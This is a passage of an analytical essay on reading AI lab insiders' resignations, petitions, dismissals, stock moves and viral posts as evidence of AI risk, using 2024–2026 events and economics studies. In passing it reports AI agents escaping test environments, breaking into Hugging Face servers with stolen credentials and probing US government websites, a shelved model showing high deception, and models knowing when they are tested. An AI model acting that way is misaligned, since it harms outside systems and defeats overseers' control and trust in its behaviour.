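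Even if the accusations were true, that alone would not make the dismissal right. WilmerHale accepted that trust had broken down but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Whether a pattern of misleading statements justifies removing a successful chief executive depends partly on values. The staff were entitled to an opinion on that, and their opinion would have been worth hearing if they had known what the statements were. If the directors had circulated Sutskever's memo on the Friday and 745 people had still signed, outsiders would at least have learned that the staff did not find the memo convincing, or did not think it justified removing him.

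## Resignations, warnings and staff statements at AI labs, 2024 to 2026

The employees who signed the 2023 letter were defending their chief executive. Most insiders who have made news since then have criticised their employers or the industry. Many of them worked on safety, so they knew more about their subject than the typical signer in 2023 did.

OpenAI lost several well-known safety staff in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe of the governance team also left that year, as did Miles Brundage, an adviser on preparing for human-level AI, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an essay on a personal website.

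Leike's complaint about computing power was the most useful to outsiders, because it could be checked against company records. Kokotajlo said he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership", which is a judgement, though one he formed as an insider. Brundage said his research would be "more impactful externally", a reason someone could also give for leaving a safe lab.

Other departures had little to do with dangerous models. The same essay reports that at least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta in the summer of 2025. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over a deal with the Pentagon while expressing "deep respect" for Altman and the team, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. Outsiders can learn something from her resignation about how OpenAI handled a military contract, but hardly anything about whether its models are safe.

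### Agreements that tied shares to silence

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Kokotajlo's refusal is still just as informative, because its value as evidence depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

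Such an agreement affects how outsiders should interpret both silence and criticism. Suppose half of the safety staff who leave a dangerous lab do so out of worry, compared with a tenth at a safe lab. With no agreement, 60% of the worried leavers criticise the lab in public, and 6% of the others do so because of grudges. Criticism then follows 33% of departures from the dangerous lab and 11.4% from the safe one, so it is evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 2.9. A quiet departure is weak evidence of safety, with a ratio of 0.67/0.886, or about 0.76.

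If an agreement reduces the share who speak out to 10% of the worried leavers and 0.5% of the others, a quiet departure has a ratio of 0.96 and is now weak evidence. The ratio for open criticism rises to 3.6, but only because the agreement deters people with grudges more than worried people. If it deterred both groups equally, criticism would be rarer but no more informative. A very bitter former employee may be as willing to forfeit shares as a worried one, so breaking such an agreement doesn't prove that someone had good evidence.

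When a lab drops these terms, several former employees may speak out within weeks because they are now free to, even if nothing has become more dangerous. Even without the agreement, many former employees still hold shares that would lose value if the public believed their criticism.

### A thousand signatures

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI each announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of tests and reached real computer systems.

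On 28 July, employees of several competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures that day. The number later rose to 1,171 and was above 1,300 by early September. Most of these people therefore signed before they could see how the public would react, though they may have known which colleagues had signed.

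A sceptic can fairly say that employees risked almost nothing by signing. They weren't asking for an immediate pause, as Stan points out, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. In June, Anthropic had itself called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Altman called the petition "very important" and said that OpenAI took part in its "language", according to a reporter's notes in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The signers also asked for tools that would slow every company, so they weren't asking their own employers to fall behind.

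The best reply is that the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines and Anthropic's chief science officer. Each of them can see a different lab's unreleased results, so their four signatures probably share fewer sources than 400 from a single lab would. If each signature had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 for the claim that AI research may soon be automated, four independent ones would have a combined ratio of about 5. If only Anthropic's staff had signed, outsiders could have suspected them of wanting to hold back OpenAI. That motive is less likely when rivals sign together, but outsiders can still suspect that all the labs would profit from slowing down together.

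Statements that commit the speaker to nothing can still be informative when speaker and listener want similar things, and these signers presumably don't want to lose control of AI. It's harder to tell how their financial interests affect what they say. Rules that slow development could reduce the value of their shares, but investors may also be impressed to hear that a company is close to automating research.

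The statement is therefore decent evidence about what senior researchers expect, but very weak evidence about whether any particular model is dangerous. Some of the 76 personal comments published with it are more informative than a signature alone. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had "been a shock". His surprise means he changed his mind, which a signature can't show because the signer may have held the same view for a decade. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, so for him the signatures were partly a way for insiders to learn one another's views.

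Nobody has published how many people the organisers asked, so outsiders can't tell how many of the labs' employees refused to sign.

### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 7 or 8 September 2026 (reports differ). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

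Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares there vested. Someone who only wanted to stop doing the work and warn people could have waited the two months, collected the first shares and posted the same message. Leaving early suggests either urgency or a wish to be believed. Coxon cited his early departure as a reason to trust him, saying he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

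It is hard to tell how much Coxon sacrificed. He has not said what the shares he gave up were worth, and his post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him. Attention on that scale can lead to jobs, donations or a book contract, so a less sincere person might also have given up the shares.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared future pressure to cut corners. This admission makes him more credible, because someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to make it. Outsiders mostly learn from his resignation how a well-placed researcher expected the race between labs to develop. It is not evidence that Anthropic had concealed a breach of its safety rules.

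Two people still at Anthropic then publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

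Outsiders should give Hubinger's 10% estimate less weight than his remark about the missing plan. He came to Anthropic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about extinction, so a high estimate from him was predictable. Nolan notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a similar estimate, typically a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from losing control of advanced AI. But few people are better placed than Hubinger to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he made the admission while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

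Anthropic had not responded to the resignation when TNW published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. If its employees expect the company to tolerate remarks like these, they sacrifice less by making them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke out that week. Willison (2026) quotes him calling the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes, while also presenting powerful AI as necessary for defence. His view is close to OpenAI's own position, so outsiders learn less from it than from Hubinger's admission.

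### Three dismissals and another resignation

Around 1 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. They disputed the company's account in an open letter to its safety oversight groups, writing that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason for his departure was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job.

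OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. It cited a breach of trust, much as the board had when it dismissed Altman, also without giving an example.

A dismissal can't be read like a resignation, because the employee didn't choose it and so it doesn't show what would make them leave. The denial is also weak evidence, because most people accused of breaking the rules would dispute it publicly whether or not they had. The company would also defend itself either way. Both sides may be right, since a researcher can break a disclosure rule for the sake of safety. METR knows what Korbak told it, and OpenAI knows whether it punished other employees who shared similar material for ordinary business reasons. Disclosing either could settle more than another exchange of statements would.

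*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that their removal could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues. If employees think a careless message to an outside evaluator could end their careers, fewer will speak, for the same reason that fewer spoke under the exit agreements. Silence at OpenAI after October should therefore reassure outsiders less than silence before it, even if the company had good reason to dismiss all three researchers.

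On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in The Atlantic. After three and a half years there, he called himself one of the company's longest-serving employees. He argued that OpenAI's culture was "broken" and that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted labs to add layers of protection against human error, as nuclear power plants do.

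Robinson had excellent access, since writing safety reports means asking what each team tested and what it skipped. It is less clear how much he gave up. He lost a salary, but someone with his length of service had probably already earned many of his shares. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, which it would have said whether Robinson was right or wrong. A company can also improve its safeguards every month and still have them become less adequate as its models grow more capable.

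On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter in Transformer calling for people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that insiders have far more information and resources to make a difference. But he thinks safety work at the labs is not slowing a dangerous race enough. Bengio is not a lab insider, so his letter adds an expert's opinion but no inside evidence. He also runs LawZero, a non-profit building what it hopes will be safer AI, and told readers that it lacked "people like you". Someone who resigns after reading the letter may not have learned anything new about their employer.

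### Leaving and speaking from inside

Employees who resign clearly give something up, and they no longer need to please a manager. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly because labs release new models every few weeks. Employees who speak out and stay can keep correcting and updating their warnings. They also still depend on the company, so their praise is less credible and their criticism more credible.

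Hubinger works at Anthropic even though he thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10%, so an employee's decision to stay is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. The earlier model of resignations assumed that an engineer gains something by leaving a dangerous lab. But someone who believes their work makes AI safer, or that a more reckless person would replace them, sees leaving as a loss and will stay however likely they think disaster is. Marks made a similar point about the companies, which he said keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

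Others may have given up. Bengio quotes Coxon telling Time that many colleagues accept the race as inevitable and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Bengio also says he spent years playing down the danger so that he could keep doing work he loved. If that is common, some employees who stay are sincere when they report a lower probability of danger than their evidence supports.

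Outsiders have to infer what an insider thinks mainly from what that person says, and consider what they risked by saying it. Hubinger and Marks risked annoying an employer that was about to go public, whereas the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* repeated a request their employers had endorsed. A resignation isn't automatically stronger evidence than a current employee's warning. An evaluator who stays and contradicts the company's account of a test may reveal more than a colleague who leaves with a general warning.

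### Who is left after the worried leave

Departures also change what outsiders can learn from the people who remain. Suppose that 60% of safety staff at a dangerous lab are worried, compared with 20% at a safe one, and that worried staff won't endorse the lab's leaders but the rest will. Before anyone leaves, a randomly chosen member of the safety staff has a 40% chance of endorsing the leaders at the dangerous lab and an 80% chance at the safe one, so an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety.

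If three-quarters of the worried staff leave each lab, the dangerous lab keeps 55 of every 100 original employees, and 40 of them (73%) endorse the leaders. The safe lab keeps 85, and 80 of them (94%) endorse the leaders. A remaining employee is then only about 1.3 times as likely to endorse the leaders at the safe lab as at the dangerous one. If all the worried staff left, everyone remaining at both labs would endorse the leaders, so an endorsement would not help outsiders tell the labs apart.

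In this example, criticism from the remaining staff is more informative after the departures. Before them, 60% of staff were worried at the dangerous lab and 20% at the safe one, a ratio of 3. Afterwards, the figures are 27% and 6%, a ratio of about 4.6. Outsiders could learn the most from a full count of the departures, which is 45 at the dangerous lab and 15 at the safe one. The arithmetic assumes that worried people are equally likely to leave either lab and that nobody replaces them. In practice, a lab can hire replacements who are comfortable with its approach, which makes its staff look even more content.

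Worried people also move between labs. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic's founders had earlier left OpenAI. Coxon, who worked at both companies, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" while Anthropic's understand the risks well. Years of such moves could produce this difference even if the two companies' models were equally dangerous. The greater alarm at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that its models are more dangerous than OpenAI's.

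If many people follow Bengio's advice, the sorting will become stronger. Outsiders would learn something from the resignations, but would then find it harder to learn from the employees who stayed. The labs might also lose the employees most likely to notice a problem.

### New facts and restated opinions

The warnings of September and October mixed claims that somebody could check with forecasts that nobody can yet test.

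| Insider | Could be checked with records or colleagues | Forecast or judgement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Models often know when people are testing them | Labs under pressure to race will cut corners | Axios |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% | Nolan |
| Marks | Senior staff are more worried than junior staff | AI could cause human extinction | Nolan |
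| Korbak and Balesni | OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR | OpenAI put its own interests before safety | ABC News |
| Robinson | Launch schedules leave too little time for care | Trial and error guarantees failures, and they are growing | Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) |

An anonymous staff survey could easily test Marks's claim about seniority, which matters because senior people usually see more of the evidence. But they also tend to have joined earlier, when a lab like Anthropic attracted mostly people who were already worried, so the survey should ask what each person thought when they joined.

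Much of the evidence behind these warnings overlaps. Coxon and Marks cited the recent hacking incidents, Robinson wrote about Hugging Face, and Bengio referred to agents escaping human control. An outsider who has already accounted for the July incidents should not count them again each time someone resigns over them. Under the earlier counting rule, the departures in autumn 2026 also provide less evidence than the headlines suggested, because Coxon and Robinson left different companies and OpenAI's three dismissed researchers did not choose to leave.

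### Judging the pauses

After the July incidents, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a pause, but accounts differ on how much they paused. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, describes a pause in "some evaluations", while Nolan describes a pause in training. Pausing a few tests is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than stopping the training of its next product.

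OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August and released GPT-6 Astra in early September, by which time it had begun training something significantly more powerful. On 25 September it stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had also escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend, despite improvements made after the Hugging Face attack. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it.

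The simplest reading is that OpenAI was being cautious, since it gave up a product launch and described specific failures. Robinson's criticism partly supports this. He thought the company was too careless, so he had no reason to exaggerate how responsibly it behaved, and he treated the failures as real. He complained that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then repairs its safeguards, and two pauses in three months fit that description. An outsider can believe both that each pause was justified and that a more careful company would have needed fewer.

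Another reading is that the pauses were publicity. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a model too powerful to release makes an impressive story. The faults OpenAI described don't fit this reading well, because customers who want an AI agent to work unsupervised are unlikely to be impressed that it deceives its makers. The Wall Street Journal also reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, although companies sometimes give newspapers such stories. The new training run in August is better evidence for this reading, since it suggests that the summer's pauses did little to slow the company.

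In their letter, the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. They had access and a grievance, so if the danger were mainly a marketing story, one would expect someone in their position to expose it. Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares, also insisted that insiders' fears were "not a marketing stunt". These statements make it less likely that the danger was invented, but they don't show that any particular pause was long enough or covered the right models.

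Subscribers to the labs' products offered a third reading in a lawsuit filed on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would reduce the value of what customers pay for. Their main evidence is that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three labs publicly agreed the same day. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier* because its signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

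One would expect staff from rival labs to sign a joint statement whether the labs were colluding or were sincerely worried and each afraid to slow down alone, so the signatures barely help to tell which is true. Amodei had openly asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei's request suggests he was trying to stay within the law, while the plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit could use Altman's reply against him.

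The suit is mostly about who has the authority to make safety decisions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own work for safety, but their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between labs control its safety. They could win or lose whether the danger is real or exaggerated. OpenAI announced its September pause and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as its own decisions, which the plaintiffs say they accept. Slowing down without waiting for rivals is some evidence that a company is being cautious rather than colluding, though a company facing such a lawsuit also has reason to be seen acting alone. Jasper Jackson raised a different objection in Transformer, arguing that scrapping the model looked right but that OpenAI should not be the one to decide.

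OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). As pauses become routine, outsiders will learn less from each announcement. They may learn more from the decision to resume, because the people who test the safeguards know whether they work. If one of those testers resigned the week training resumed, or publicly confirmed that the new safeguards had passed a test they once failed, outsiders would learn more than they did from the original pause.

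## How investors and the public read insiders' choices

Few outsiders read resignation letters closely. Many more notice that a share price has fallen or that a post has 100 million views, and they treat the number as a summary of what better-informed people think. A share price can summarize private information about a company's profits well, but a view count is a much poorer guide to anything except attention.

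### Why a moving price discourages copying

Signing a letter is no harder for the 700th person than for the 7th, but a share gets more expensive as people buy it. Avery and Zemsky (1998) show in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that this rise in price can be enough to prevent herding.

Suppose a share in a lab will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy. A third trader with a bad signal now has two signals for the share and one against, so values it at $70. If the price were still $50, the third trader would buy too, and a cascade would begin as it did with the letter. But a dealer who has also learned from the first two purchases will set the price at about $84. At that price the third trader sells, and everyone can infer the bad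 signal. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so a trader's only advantage is their own signal, and they do best by acting on it.

In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005), Cipriani and Guarino tested this with 216 students in New York and London. In the main sessions, twelve traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing, with the same values and signals as in the example. The table covers the moments when buys outnumbered sells by at least two, or sells outnumbered buys by at least two, and the next trader's signal pointed the other way.

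| What the trader did | Price fixed at 50 | Price moved with each trade |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the others | 52% | 12% |
| Did not trade | 26% | 42% |
| Followed their own signal | 22% | 46% |

Even the 12% may not have been imitating anyone, since 10% of decisions still went against the trader's signal when buying and selling were balanced and there was no majority to follow.

The moving price had drawbacks too. Traders sat out more often as it approached 0 or 100, perhaps because they could then lose much more on a single trade. Some also bet against the market even though their own signal agreed with it, on 19% of the occasions when they could. As a result, the final price was on average 12 points from where it would have been if everyone had followed their signal. An investor with worrying private news about a lab might similarly do nothing while its shares are soaring, and the price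 would then not fully reflect investors' doubts.

Herding returns when traders know better than the dealer whether there is any news. Suppose the dealer thinks there is only a 10% chance that a lab has produced an important test result, and that without one the share is worth $50 and people trade at random. Two purchases then raise the price only to about $54. Someone who knows there is a result, but has a bad signal about what it means, still values the share at $70 after seeing those purchases, so they buy. Avery and Zemsky find that this kind of herding need not distort the price, because the dealer gives less weight to trades made during it. If the market is also unsure how well informed the traders are, the price can be badly wrong for a while. This is a realistic risk for an AI lab's shares, because outsiders can rarely tell whether heavy selling comes from people who have heard about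 a test or from people copying them.

Cipriani and Guarino later repeated the experiment with financial professionals in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. The professionals seldom herded when the price adjusted fully. In another version, only the traders knew whether there had been any news, so the price didn't fully adjust. The professionals herded more in that version, but less than the theory predicts.

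None of this protects investors in a private lab very well, because everyone in a funding round or tender offer usually pays one agreed price. A fund that joins because two famous funds have joined pays no more than they did. This is closer to the fixed-price case in the experiment, in which more than half of the traders who should have doubted the crowd followed it.

### A price is an opinion about profit

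Outsiders want to know whether a safety decision is good for the world, but even a share price that combined everyone's information perfectly would only measure the decision's value to shareholders. Suppose a finished model would earn a lab $10 billion but has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $2 trillion and wipe out the lab, which is worth $200 billion. Shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is $4 billion, so releasing the model gives them an expected gain of about $6 billion. The world's expected loss is $40 billion, which makes the release a terrible idea. If the leaders hold the model back, the lab's market value should fall by about $6 billion, even though the decision was right and every investor understood the danger.

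In its explanation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic argues that company law pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests even where a business harms people who never agreed to bear that harm. Investors' descriptions of risk likewise focus on harm to the company. Asked about AI models going rogue, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described an operational risk that could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, slower launches and a loss of customers' trust.

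The price might even rise after a halt, if investors decide that a model too dangerous to release must be well ahead of its rivals. So an outsider can't tell from the direction of the move whether investors approve of the lab's caution.

### Investors and customers in November 2023

OpenAI had no listed shares when its board dismissed Sam Altman, so people watched the shares of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft knew little more than anyone else, since its chief executive learned of the dismissal moments before the public did, according to Fortune (2023).

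Microsoft's shares closed down 1.7% on the Friday and rose 2.1% on Monday to a record $377.44, after the company said it was hiring Altman, according to CNN's *Microsoft stock hits all-time high after hiring former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Some accounts say the shares fell by nearly 3%. CNN's percentages imply closing prices of about $376 on Thursday and $370 on Friday, so the shares gained less than half a percent over the two days. Jones (2023) calculated that Microsoft had added $63 billion in value by midday on Monday, but that counts from Friday's low price. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, rose 2.3% on the same Monday, so some of Microsoft's gain may have been unrelated to Altman.

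Traders were judging how the crisis would affect Microsoft. On Monday it looked as though Microsoft might hire OpenAI's leaders and most of its staff without buying the company, which would have been good for Microsoft's shareholders whether or not Altman had misled his board.

The stakes that venture capital funds held in OpenAI might become worthless if all its employees moved to Microsoft. Most of the funds had bought in that April at a valuation of $29 billion, about a third of the valuation in the tender offer then in progress. They had no control over the board. Two people with direct knowledge told Fortune that some were exploring legal action, and Bloomberg reported that several investors were considering writing down their stakes to zero. More than a hundred of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic, according to The Information, and others approached Google and Microsoft.

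The threatened lawsuits were a way to put pressure on the board. A fund about to lose its stake would consider suing whether the accusations against Altman were true or false, so the threat is almost no evidence either way. Investors normally write down a stake because they think it is worth less, but news that they are considering it also puts pressure on a board that is still negotiating. The customers were mostly judging, sensibly, whether their supplier would still exist in a month. Each one that left would have made OpenAI's collapse more likely, as in a bank run, but their calls were almost no evidence of what the directors had seen.

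These reactions showed that dismissing Altman was disruptive, and if the board had not prepared for them, it had planned badly. That would be a fault in the board's procedure, and it doesn't settle whether Altman had been honest.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic's buyers had much more warning. The company describes its governance as "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It explains that it must by law balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders.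 Buyers of ordinary shares therefore get very little say over whether the company pauses a model.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to the public could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. If so, the price already allows for some costly safety decisions, and only a surprise should move it. For example, if investors expect Anthropic to give up $5 billion of profit a year for safety, the shares needn't move when it announces a pause that costs $5 billion, although the company has made a real sacrifice. A fall after a pause may mean only that investors had expected the leaders to be less cautious.

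After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, the AI investor Azeem Azhar wrote, in a comment quoted by SiliconANGLE, that if the company was intellectually honest, "this risk better appear on their S-1". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did warn investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranks these warnings among the most extreme that any company has made when going public.

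Other readers thought Anthropic had said too little. Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary ones, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings are far stronger than a normal company's but much milder than what Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had written publicly a few weeks earlier.

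Azhar's test was too easy to pass to tell outsiders much. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company hid from them, so careful lawyers would include a sentence about catastrophe whether the executives put its probability at 0.1% or at 20%. Outsiders learn more from statements that Anthropic had a commercial reason to leave out. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". That warning is also partly legal caution, but it is weak evidence against the theory that Anthropic talks about danger purely because doing so is good for business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as also making clear that it would accept outside evaluators even if other labs didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry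 did. Investors would like to hear that, so it is weak evidence of what the leaders would do in an emergency.

### Whether a departure has moved the shares

Coxon left before Anthropic had a public share price. Since trading began in November, no insider's departure has visibly moved the shares, though they have traded only briefly and in a turbulent market. They fell by more than 10% on the second day, during a wider sell-off in AI companies (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). They dropped below the offer price of $83 within a week and lost another 8% on 25 November, amid bad inflation figures and new tariffs (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*).

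In that period, only the departure of Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, got much notice. Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) relayed rumours on 25 November that he was going to OpenAI, and mentioned no safety motive. Tariffs and inflation are much better explanations for that day's 8% fall than this news, though someone looking for a pattern could connect the two.

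A real effect would be hard to detect in shares this volatile. Suppose the price typically moves 6% a day for unrelated reasons, and a safety researcher's resignation lowers it by 1% on average. A study would need to average about 144 such resignations before the effect was twice the standard error. A single departure that left the price unchanged would therefore be almost no evidence about whether investors took it seriously, and even weaker evidence about whether they should.

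### Shortcuts for people who can't check

Members of the public have no money at stake in most labs and little time to study them. Voters face a similar problem with long ballot measures. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance proposals, some backed by insurers and others by consumer advocates or lawyers. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed more than 300 people in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, and published the results in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). Among voters who knew little about the proposals, those who knew which ones the insurance industry wanted voted much like people who knew the details, but those who didn't know the industry's position did not.

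Lupia's shortcut worked because everyone could guess that insurers wanted to avoid forced price cuts. A lab's interests are much less obvious. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' view that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. But frightening people could also lead to stricter laws and drive away customers. An outsider who can't tell whether a lab gains or loses from a warning doesn't know which way to correct for its bias. The shortcut is more useful for judging individual employees, whose interests are sometimes clear. For example, an employee who still owns shares and supports a costly pause is probably not doing it for the money.

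People seem to respond to what an advocate has personally done. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2018) examines a campaign to promote solar panels in 58 US towns. Volunteer organisers who had themselves installed panels through the scheme recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. The organisers weren't assigned at random, and the keenest may have been better at persuading people, but participants in the paper's survey experiments also took an organiser's own panels as a sign of sincere belief. By analogy, a researcher who gives up shares to resign should persuade more people than one who only posts a warning. However, nobody can inspect the danger that led the researcher to resign in the way a neighbour can see that solar panels work.

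The public also discounts predictable support to some extent. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found in *Media Bias and Influence* (2011) that US newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates influenced readers less when the endorsements matched the paper's usual politics. This is roughly how people should treat advice according to the models of biased advisers.

### A hundred million views

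Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, at least 16 times as many as Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2026) calls the two posts "nearly identical" and puts Leike's at 6.1 million views. It also reports about 1 million views in 48 hours for a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril".

Coxon's post is unlikely to have contained 16 times as much evidence as Leike's. Leike's complaint about computing power could be checked, whereas Coxon mostly made a forecast. Fortune attributes the difference in popularity to reach and a more receptive political climate. People copying one another probably contributed too. Social networks display how popular a post is and show popular posts to more people, much as a song's early downloads on the music website led to more downloads.

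View counts also don't measure how many people saw a post or changed their minds because of it. The same user can be counted several times, and people who scroll past the post or share it to mock it are counted too. SiliconANGLE reports that many of the hundreds of industry observers who responded to Coxon were alarmed and others had doubts, but people who comment in public are an unusual group.

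A poll that asked the same people about AI before and after the post would be better evidence of a change in belief, though AI news other than Coxon could also have changed their answers that week. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could show the post to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they trust Anthropic. They should ask both questions because a reader who becomes more afraid of AI might also come to trust a company more if its staff speak freely.

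### One warning, opposite conclusions

People often judge whether someone is an expert by what the person concludes. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman demonstrated this in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011). They asked about 1,500 Americans whether a fictional scientist with excellent credentials was a trustworthy expert. When he described climate change as a serious, established risk, people with individualistic and hierarchical values were more than 70 percentage points less likely to accept him as an expert than people with egalitarian and communitarian values. When he called the evidence unsettled, the first group was more than 50 points more likely to accept him.

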